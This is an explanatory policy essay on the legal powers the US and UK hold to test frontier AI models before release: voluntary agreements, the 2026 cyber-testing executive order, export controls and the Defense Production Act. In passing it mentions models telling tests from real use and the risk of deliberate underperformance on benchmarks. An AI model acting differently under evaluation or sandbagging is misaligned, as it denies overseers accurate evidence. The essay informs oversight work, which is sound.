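# The legal authority governments need to evaluate frontier AI risks

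## The kinds of power a government can hold over AI developers

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write computer code, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A small number of companies train them, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the United States. Some of these abilities could help an attacker break into a utility's network or help a novice make a biological weapon, so governments want to know what a new model can do, preferably before its public release. A government's legal powers over the companies determine whether it can find out and what it can do if the model appears dangerous. In the United States, those powers were still unsettled in late 2026.

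### Why developers know first

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models. Under this definition, a model can leave the category without changing, once more advanced models appear. Legislators need a more stable definition, so they usually set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, such as more than 10^26 operations.

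An evaluation tests a model and its safeguards to find out what harm the model could do or enable. Testing is necessary because a model learns its abilities from large amounts of data, and new ones sometimes emerge unpredictably, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. This problem has become worse as models have become better at telling a test from real use.

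The developer runs the first tests because it holds the model. Its staff can probe the model during training and long before any customer uses it, and the company has commercial reasons to keep what it learns private. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) puts the developers' lead over the institutions that have to defend against misuse at "weeks or months". They had in mind Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but held back from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials had time to prepare because Anthropic chose to tell them about the model. The company gave access to selected private organizations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, found that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on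 a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take people about 20 hours.

### From a request to an order

A government can ask a developer to cooperate, require it to provide information, examine its model, or stop the model's development, release or use. Each option is more forceful than the one before, and in practice they differ in what happens when the developer refuses.

A government needs almost no legal authority to ask developers to cooperate voluntarily. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told several agencies to design a voluntary testing framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials finalized the framework in August but had still not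 published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On September 29, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a broader accord. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and its text left open the possibility of making the steps law later.

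A developer that refuses a request breaks no law, and no court will order it to comply, but officials may still have ways to put pressure on it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's framework is voluntary "in name only". As evidence, it cites what happened after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models on June 12. Two weeks later OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it was limiting the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and in July the administration reportedly cleared a broad release. This sequence suggests that OpenAI complied out of fear, but that is an inference, and it may have complied because it did not want to be blamed for a cyberattack. Ball and Frazier think the wish to avoid such blame might persuade leading developers to accept testing before release, though they call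 the developers' agreement the biggest "if" in their proposal.

Pressure is a poor substitute for a legal power. It works best on companies that want something from the government, and it has no published criteria or obvious route of appeal. For example, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump created in October 2026, warned AI companies that delayed notification of incidents "will not be tolerated". But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting that same week, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

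A government can legally require developers to provide information. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute compares in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer that withholds a required report breaks the law, and the state can seek a civil penalty. But a developer can meet every reporting duty without giving the government access to the model, so officials still have to rely on the developer's own tests. If the developer never tested for a particular danger, it has no result to report, and if its tests were weak, officials have only its description of them to go on.

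A power to examine lets evaluators, who may be government staff or government-approved outside assessors, work on the model directly. The version that customers use refuses many dangerous requests, so a test of that version largely measures the refusals and may miss what the model is able to do. For this reason, developers frequently give the US government's evaluators versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to the NIST (2026) announcement of expanded testing agreements. A compulsory power that covered only the public version would give evaluators less access than some developers already give them voluntarily.

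Legislators can deal with a developer that refuses an examination in two main ways. They can let the agency seek a court order, after which continued refusal brings fines or a finding of contempt. Or they can make the examination a condition of release, so that a developer that refuses cannot put its product on the market. Court proceedings may well take longer than the weeks before a launch. A condition of release avoids this problem, but it comes close to a licensing system, which is much harder to get through a legislature.

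The power to examine a developer does not include the power to act on the findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that a draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would require frontier companies to hire a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

Stopping a model is the most forceful step, and the United States has taken it once. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the company's account, quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), it had to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so the public lost access altogether. The department uses this kind of letter, which trade lawyers call an "is-informed letter", to notify a single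 company that it needs a license for particular exports. This one covered any export, reexport or transfer of the two models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department withdrew the requirement on June 30, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

If Anthropic had kept serving foreign users without a license, it would have violated export control law, which carries heavy fines and, for willful violations, prison terms. This gives the government real power to stop some activities, but the letter's terms covered exports and foreign access, so American staff could have kept training the models and using them inside the company. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal authority was plausible but the facts behind it were unclear.

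A government can hold a more forceful power while lacking a milder one. For example, it may be able to stop a model but have no legal right to examine it. This makes it harder to resolve what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may choose measures that don't work or do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed. Powers to obtain information and examine models are the ways out of the dilemma, because an official who can only make a request or impose a ban has to guess.

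### Authority, mandate and capacity

Debates about AI oversight often fail to distinguish between an agency's authority, mandate and capacity. Authority is a legal power, enforceable in court, to make someone do or stop doing something. A mandate is the set of tasks that a legislature or president has assigned to the agency, with or without the authority to carry them out. Capacity is the staff, money, computing power and security clearances that the agency needs to use its authority.

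The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic shows that, even within one department, an office can have the mandate and expertise to evaluate AI models without the authority to act on what it finds. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce office that tests frontier models, has a mandate to evaluate them and, according to Transformer, some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But it has no authority, and neither developers nor other federal officials have a legal duty to listen to it. The power to restrict exports belongs to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the order, but Transformer concludes that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and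 that the law did not require it to (S&P Global, 2026).

More money would not have closed that gap. UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and also lacks regulatory powers.

### Where legal authority comes from in the United States

Every federal power over a private company must come from the Constitution, usually through Congress. The Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate and foreign commerce by passing statutes. A statute can impose duties on companies directly, or it can authorize an agency to write regulations, which are legally binding as long as the agency stays within the statute. The letter to Anthropic relied on such a chain of legal authority. A letter to the Commerce Secretary from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), a House member, traced it from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to the Export Administration Regulations to a license requirement for one company's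 models. No comparable chain of authority exists for testing frontier AI, although some members of Congress want to create one, for instance through the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026. State legislatures can pass their own laws without permission from Congress, but Congress can override those laws through what is called pre-emption.

An executive order is a written directive from the president. It has legal force only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated, as Richards explains in *Executive Orders* (2021), a guide from Congress's research service. The president runs the executive branch and can therefore tell its agencies what to do. An AI company is outside the executive branch, so to bind it the president needs a statute that covers it or one of the few constitutional powers, mostly military and diplomatic, that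 might apply.

The leading case on presidential action without a statute is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not halt production. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court struck the order down. No statute authorized the seizure, and a few years earlier Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle labor disputes. Courts still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. Where Congress has been silent, there is a "zone of twilight" in which the outcome tends to depend more on events than on theory. A presidential order that forced developers to submit to testing, with no statute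 behind it, would probably start in that zone at best.

An executive order can bind private businesses if a statute authorizes it. In April 2020, President Trump tried to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. President Biden relied on the same act in a 2023 order that required AI developers to test their models, and Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. So even an order with a plausible statutory basis may last only until a later president rescinds it.

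Executive Order 14409 instructs cabinet secretaries and agency heads and does not attempt to compel anyone outside government. Under one clause, its section on frontier models cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that coverage will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

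In addition to legal powers, an agency needs an appropriation, which is a law that allows it to spend. Without one, it cannot hire evaluators. Executive Order 14409 depends on the funds that agencies already have. It calls for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, led by the Treasury, but the Treasury had made no specific budget request for it for the following year, according to the Congressional Research Service. Appropriations can occasionally also confirm an agency's authority. The Supreme Court has held that Congress ratified an earlier executive order when it funded an agency to carry out the functions that the order had transferred to it. But that order moved work within government, and inferring from a line in a budget that private companies must hand over their models would go much further.

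Finally, a government can use contracts to obtain what it has no power to order. A department that buys AI services can make testing a term of the contract, which a court can enforce. However, a developer that does not need the government's business can refuse to sign.

### The developer that declines

A hypothetical case helps show how these powers differ. An American developer has finished training a model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Its engineers already use the model every day, and the company plans to release it to the public in three weeks. Federal officials hear of the plan and ask to test the model first, with its safeguards removed, but the developer declines.

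The case resembles that of Mythos, except that Anthropic held its model back from general release and let outsiders examine it. Here the developer has done neither, and no federal statute requires it to. The developer is not necessarily reckless, since it may have run careful tests of its own, or it may fear that a government copy would leak or that a rival will launch first. Officials cannot tell whether it is reckless, because they have only the information the company has chosen to share.

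The refusal also hampers defenses that require no power over the developer. Ball and Frazier describe one in which the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, draws on a federal response fund to help hospitals, utilities and local governments find and fix their weaknesses. The director can do this only after judging that a specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently. Test results from CAISI could support that judgment. Without them, the director has three weeks to decide and only the developer's word to rely on.

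## Testing by agreement with developers

Most of the leading American developers have at some point voluntarily agreed to let government evaluators test their models. Neither the United States nor Britain has a law written to compel such access, so most of what the two governments know first-hand about unreleased models comes from these agreements.

### How an evaluation works

The agency and the developer first sign an agreement, often a memorandum of understanding. It can set out which models the agency will see, when, and what its staff must keep secret. Secrecy matters to the developer because an unreleased model is among its most valuable trade secrets. Executive Order 14409, on voluntary cyber testing, calls for protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, but it gives companies no right they could enforce against the government. A developer's remedy for a leak would have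 to come from its own agreement or another law, such as the criminal statute that forbids federal employees to disclose trade secrets.

The developer then gives the evaluators some form of access. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) lists some possibilities for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and cyber agency. The NSA could use a model through a service that the company controls, run a version inside a government system, or get access in order to test the security of classified networks. If evaluators use the company's service, the developer may be able to see their questions and can cut off their access at any moment. A copy inside a government system lets them ask questions that they could never send to a company's servers, such as ones that draw on classified knowledge of weapons. CAISI's agreements allow testing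 in classified environments, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency.

To test hacking ability, evaluators may ask the model to find a flaw in a program or let it attack a simulated computer network, called a cyber range. They repeat each test because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time, and they record how often it succeeds, how much help it needs and what the attempt costs. They can run older models on the same tasks to see whether the new one is more capable. Evaluators may also leave the safeguards on and try to get around them, to learn how hard it would be for an outsider to misuse the model.

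The evaluators report their findings to the developer, which decides how to respond. It can strengthen its safeguards, limit the release or do nothing. NIST therefore describes the improvements that its agreements support as voluntary. Developers publish some of the findings in the technical documents released with new models. Transformer reports that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found fewer, or its findings may have stayed confidential.

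The agreement and the classification level of the results determine what an agency can tell the rest of the government. Staff from other agencies can learn about a model by taking part in CAISI's evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security. NIST's announcement does not specify what CAISI may share with agencies that did not take part, or whether the developer must consent.

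The public now learns very little because in June 2026 the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story, describes this as a pause while agencies carried out the executive order. Republican senator Ted Budd objected in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), asking the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and publish its research as far as possible. The center was still not publishing in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This weakens voluntary testing because publicity is one of the few ways an agency without authority can put pressure on developers, and a developer that ignores a finding no longer risks seeing it in a CAISI report.

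### The American agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. xAI had signed one by March 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025). After the institute became CAISI, it renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that both partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda in May 2026.

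On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before release, further assessment afterwards, and research. Transformer reports that later that month the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the three agreements. The center has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

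By the time of the May announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. If it did them all after the first agreements, it completed about two a month, a respectable pace for a small office. But the count appears to include models already on the market, and NIST does not say how long each evaluation took or how often developers changed anything as a result.

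CAISI can test some models without an agreement. The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run the models. CAISI published evaluations of DeepSeek models in September 2025 and May 2026. This kind of testing can begin only after release, when attackers can download the model too.

### The executive order on cyber testing

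Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), so accounts from that month describe a text that never took effect. An earlier version of the order allowed a testing period of up to 90 days, but some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

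The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They use it to set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early.

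The official text allows the government up to 30 days of access to a model before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners, so the government would normally see the model well before the public does. News reports often describe this period as the last month before public release. TechRadar, for example, wrote of a month before models reach the market. The official text sets no minimum period, so a developer that offered three days would still be taking part.

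The order is also narrower than CAISI's agreements, which deal with national security risks in general. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the order's threshold.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objects that the program is only partly voluntary. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), he wrote that a company can decline to share its model but cannot refuse the "covered" label, which the NSA assigns using a benchmark the company cannot see or contest. He is right about the label, but it creates no legal duty under the order, and the NSA can hardly benchmark an unreleased model that the developer has not shared. His objection is stronger after a model's release, when the NSA can test the public version. Officials might then cite the label to justify another measure, such as an export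 restriction.

US officials completed the voluntary testing framework by its August 1 deadline. The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The White House planned to show the details only to participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Allied governments did not know whether they could count as trusted partners. Constantin (*The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026) argues that a secret threshold combined with a 30-day window amounts to a gate that developers must pass. That would be true only if developers felt unable to bypass it, which outsiders cannot judge without knowing who has taken part.

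Later in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He did not name any participating company or say whether one had shared an unreleased model, and his remarks did not establish that the program was fully running. The White House had already told developers that the program would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Early testing matters most for these models because a developer cannot recall them once people have copies.

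### Britain's institute and the December 2026 test

UK AISI also depends on developers' consent. The British government set it up in 2023 inside a ministry, without an act of Parliament, and Transformer notes that it lacks direct regulatory powers. Instead, it has influence by contributing its work to regulatory regimes and working with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps defend British networks. It also has a memorandum of understanding with CAISI on sharing research and model testing.

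A test that UK AISI reported on December 1, 2026 shows how much evaluators can learn when a developer cooperates. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* describes how two OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network that was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised it without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research along the way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat even the institute's small, weakly defended test network only that April.

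The attack was easier than a real one because no one was defending the network, whereas a company's security staff might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the evaluators intended. The success rate leaves out any runs the models did not complete. The safeguards were off, so the result measures what the models can do and gives little indication of what an ordinary customer could get from them. Even so, it is a large jump from one generation of a company's models to the next, and the institute says that it supports OpenAI's own decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk.

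Even so, the institute could not have ordered OpenAI to delay either model on the strength of the result.

### A proposal for a short testing period

Ball and Frazier published their proposal on the same day CAISI announced its three new agreements. They doubt that the president can force developers to submit to testing, and argue that he does not need to. Under their proposal, a developer would give CAISI any model with materially new capabilities two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that the model endangered critical infrastructure or other networks, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would help potential victims prepare. The proposal works only if developers care enough about blame to take part, CAISI can finish testing in time, and CISA can use what CAISI tells it.

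Ball and Frazier wanted CAISI to do the testing, using publicly disclosed, objective evaluations. The executive order that followed a month later instead relies on classified benchmarks and has the NSA decide which models are covered. Keeping tests classified makes it harder for a company to train a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on them, but the company then has to take the result on trust, when it could have checked and disputed the result of a public test.

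Developers may agree to testing to avoid bad publicity and perhaps head off a stricter, mandatory regime. Ball and Frazier imagine a lab releasing a model with strong hacking abilities days before the November elections. Losing candidates could claim that attackers had used the model to undermine election systems, and the lab would find the claim hard to dismiss. A short test would protect the lab from headlines saying it had bypassed the government.

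Good evidence suggests that leading companies want to be seen as cooperative. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the June order, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it "gets the balance right" (TechRadar). Six companies signed the accord on self-policing in September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But signing a general promise is easier for a company than holding back a finished product.

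The British experience is less encouraging. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), a late September article based on press reports, said the two companies might not give UK AISI access to their new models. For Anthropic, it would be the second time in a month that it had declined to submit a model. The institute's December results show that OpenAI did provide access to at least some of its new models. But both companies have among the longest records of voluntary testing, and the fear of blame did not guarantee their cooperation even with a capable evaluator.

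Fear of blame can also discourage testing. A developer that releases a model after a government warning looks worse than one that was never warned, so a company that expects bad results has a reason to avoid the test. The fear is weakest when an attack is hard to trace to a particular model. Small or new developers with less reputation to protect may worry even less about blame.

Ball and Frazier say that CISA would have to protect information about a model as carefully as it protects vulnerability reports from private security researchers, or labs would conclude that cooperation leads to leaks. Disputes with other parts of the government could also add to a lab's doubts about cooperating. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax some limits on military use, and Anthropic sued. The NSA still kept using versions of Mythos experimentally, so a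 dispute with one agency does not always end cooperation with another.

CAISI's record of more than 40 evaluations makes it plausible that it can test models' hacking abilities quickly enough. A model can attack a simulated network at any hour, evaluators can run many attempts at once, and a computer can often check whether an attempt succeeded. Preparing a realistic test and interpreting its results take longer, and the setup error in the British test shows that even an experienced team makes mistakes. Biological risks are harder to assess in three weeks, because evaluators may need scientists to judge whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory. CAISI's director also resigned in August after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

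The model may also change during the test. If CAISI reports a weakness in the second week and the developer alters the safeguards in the third, the public receives a version that CAISI has not examined. A retest would need more time, which the developer can refuse to give.

The proposal is probably weakest on whether CISA can act on the findings. CISA's response fund can pay for vulnerability assessments, malware analysis and network protection, but a model's launch may not count as the imminent "specific significant incident" that the law requires. A significant incident is one likely to do demonstrable harm to, for example, the country's security or economy, or to public health and safety. Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a model with strong hacking abilities would probably qualify, because even a couple dozen criminals with such a model could do widespread economic damage.

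The harm would probably be large enough, but the word "specific" is a problem. A test can show that a model makes attacks on hospitals much easier without showing which hospital someone will attack, or when. A cautious lawyer might say that a product launch raises the general risk but is not itself an incident. Ball and Frazier assign this judgment to CISA's director, but the statute gives the formal declaration to the Secretary of Homeland Security, so a second official would have to agree within the same few weeks. CAISI's agreement with the developer would also have to allow CAISI to share the result with CISA.

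The executive order offers a way to avoid some of these problems, through measures that don't require officials to declare an incident. It directs CISA to speed up the defense of civilian federal systems and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, in some cases including covered frontier models. But CISA's binding directives apply only to civilian federal agencies. A private hospital can ignore CISA's advice, and may not have the staff to follow it.

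### When a developer withdraws, limits access or releases early

A developer can stop cooperating. Officials keep what they have learned, subject to the confidentiality terms, but it may not apply to the next model, which could be very different. Officials can publicly criticize the company or buy from its competitors. Any harsher response needs a separate legal power, and using it against a company that had volunteered would discourage others from volunteering.

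Partial cooperation is harder for outsiders to notice. A developer might provide the customer version of its model, limit the number of questions, or offer access for only a few days, and then truthfully announce that the government had tested the model. Evaluators could correct the impression of a full test by publishing the test conditions, but CAISI has stopped publishing.

A developer can also release its model before the evaluators finish. The order cannot be used to make the developer wait, because the section on frontier models rules out mandatory preclearance. If the developer controls access to the model, it can still respond to a late finding by strengthening safeguards or suspending some uses, but it cannot do this for a model whose weights it has openly released.

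The government can damage its own access too. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost the use of Mythos 5 during the dispute over export controls that the Commerce Department had started.

### Advantages over compulsion

There is a strong case for voluntary testing. Two agencies had working arrangements with frontier developers within about a year of each other, without waiting for a legislature to define a frontier model. NIST says CAISI wrote its agreements to be flexible enough for rapid advances in AI. A statute, by contrast, can fix a list of tests that soon goes out of date. The executive order also produced a finished framework in two months, but officials have not shown publicly how well it works.

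Cooperation can also give evaluators better information. The developer's engineers know where a model behaves oddly and how to get the best performance from it, and they can explain this in a phone call. A company under a legal order may route every question through its lawyers and provide only what the order requires. It might also run fewer risky experiments of its own, in case the government later demands the results. A developer that expects help with its safeguards has more reason to be candid.

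But these advantages depend on which developers volunteer. Those with the best tests and the least to hide may be the most willing to agree, so officials could have excellent information about careful companies and none about a reckless one. A legal power to require testing need not undermine cooperation, because officials could continue to test by agreement and use the power only when a developer refused. Companies would, however, negotiate knowing that the power existed.

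### The developer with three weeks left

Officials can still make a better offer to the hypothetical developer that refuses a test three weeks before launch. They could ask to test only the model's hacking ability, on a computer system the company controls, for ten days. CISA could promise to protect the results. If the developer already has an agreement with CAISI, the tests could begin almost as soon as it accepts. Otherwise the two sides will spend some of the three weeks negotiating confidentiality.

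The executive order fits this case poorly. Its 30-day period comes before a release to trusted partners, but this developer plans to release its model directly to the public. The NSA cannot benchmark the model without access to it. The order also does not restrict the engineers who already use the model every day.

Suppose the developer changes its mind with ten days left, and CAISI finds that the model can break into well-defended networks. The developer might strengthen its safeguards or postpone the launch. If the agreement allows it, CAISI could also tell CISA, which could then use the evidence to warn hospitals and utilities. But ten days is not long for a small utility to find and fix its weaknesses, and the developer could still release the model on schedule.

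If the developer keeps refusing, officials can get the public version on the day of release. To test the model earlier, they would need to find authority to compel access in statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes.

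## Whether existing US law lets a president compel testing

The main laws that might let a president compel testing are the Defense Production Act of 1950, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the Communications Act of 1934 and the export control laws. They offer far more support for requesting the results of tests a company has already run than for taking a copy of its model.

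### Priority contracts and incentives

The Defense Production Act (DPA) grants powers for "national defense". *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey from the Institute for Law and AI, notes that Congress has repeatedly widened this term, which now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The original act had seven titles, of which I, III and VII survive. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let the other four expire in 1953, including one that allowed the president to requisition property. That title would have been the most direct way to get hold of a model.

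Under Title I, the president can make a company accept a government contract and perform it ahead of other work, if he considers the contract "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". An agency could place a priority order for access to an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. Testing would probably qualify as a defense purpose, since official guidance that Bullock and colleagues cite lists cyberattacks among the dangers such orders can address.

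Title I only gives the government a power to buy. Commerce Department regulations let a business reject a priority order for something it does not supply, and a developer could argue that it sells only finished models with safeguards. That argument would be less convincing from a company that already voluntarily gives evaluators unfinished versions or versions without safeguards. The exception is in the regulations, not the act, so a president could try to override it. But as Bullock and colleagues acknowledge, it is unclear whether the act lets the government demand goods or services that a company does not ordinarily provide.

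Title I also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities". In theory, the government could reserve scarce AI chips for developers that accept testing, or order the others to prioritize different work over training dangerous models. Bullock and colleagues think such an aggressive use is unlikely, and no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. It would also face a scarcity test, which requires the president to find that a material is "scarce and critical" and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes this test as a general condition of Title I, but in the Defense Production Act itself it applies to controls on the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. It would therefore hamper a plan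 to ration chips more than it would hamper a single testing contract.

Title III funds production needed for national defense through loans, purchases and subsidies. The Trump administration has used it freely. In October 2026 it announced $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York and up to $50 million for power transmission in Virginia and West Virginia, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The government could make testing a condition of an award to an AI developer, but the developer could avoid testing by turning down the money.

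### The reporting requirement of 2023

Section 705 of Title VII comes closest to a testing power. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, and inspect a company's records, premises or property. The information must be "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act, but the president has discretion to judge whether it is. If a company defies a subpoena, a court can order it to comply, and willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The Commerce Department, which exercises this power for the president, has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defense. Before 2023, its last survey of the AI industry was in 1994.

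President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 put section 705 to a new use by directing the department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", powerful general-purpose models that could threaten national security. Until the department chose another threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report on their training runs, on who held the models' weights, on how they protected both, and on the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order also covered owners of very large computing clusters.

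The order did not name the section of the DPA it relied on. Bullock and colleagues infer that it was section 705, based on the order's wording and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's description of the exercise as a survey. The Commerce Department began requiring reports by late January 2024 but published almost nothing about them.

The order's text was narrower than the model-testing requirement Ball and Frazier describe. It required companies to report test results to the government, but until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, this covered only whatever relevant tests the companies had chosen to run. The order did not give government staff the right to test models themselves.

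In September 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have turned these demands into a regular procedure. Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the department if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The department would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The advance notice was probably the most useful part, because officials would have learned of a model before it existed.

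The Commerce Department never finalized its proposed reporting rule. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which ended the presidential instruction behind both the reports and the proposed rule. The revocation did not change section 705 of the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order similar reports without new legislation if the act was still in force.

### Whether a power to survey reaches the model

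Republican officials and some industry groups questioned the 2023 order's legality, but no one had challenged it in court by mid-2024. One objection was that the DPA exists to promote production and cannot support restrictions on it. Bullock and colleagues find this unconvincing, because safety testing is as much a part of making a sophisticated product as molding its parts. They cite a 2018 survey of the supply chain for the C-17 military aircraft, which devoted more than ten pages to companies' spending on physical and cyber security. Section 705 also does not require a declared emergency.

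The critics have a better argument from history. Past surveys covered an industry at one point in time, whereas the 2023 order required reports indefinitely. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the act in 1992, he objected that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data on industry would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". His remark does not bind a court, but it suggests that even the executive branch once took a narrower view of the power.

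Ball and Frazier go further and argue that forcing a company to disclose a model does not fit neatly under any part of the DPA. They call Title VII a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the act, and see its information power as a way to find weak points in supply chains.

They are probably right about the model, but section 705 gives officials a good claim to existing test results, because those are records and the president can require records and reports. New tests are harder to justify. Officials can use a survey to make a company compile figures it has never put together before, but weeks of experiments on a model's ability to assist with biological weapons go well beyond that, and a court could rule either way.

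For government evaluators to test the model themselves, officials would have to rely on the power to inspect property. The weights belong to the developer and sit on computers that it owns or rents, so officials could argue that running the model there is inspection. But the statute lists property alongside books, records and premises, and courts often interpret a general word in light of the words around it. Congress was presumably thinking of factory visits in 1950. Copying the weights to a government system would go further than running the model on the developer's computers. The developer might also claim compensation for a taking, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property.

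Even on the broadest reading, section 705 only lets officials obtain information. They could not use it to delay a release while they studied that information.

### A law that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, and those provisions lapsed on September 30, 2025. Congress revived them that November, but only until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A defense bill that December extended them to September 30, 2026. A stopgap spending law then extended them to December 11, 2026, according to its text in the Congressional Record (2026).

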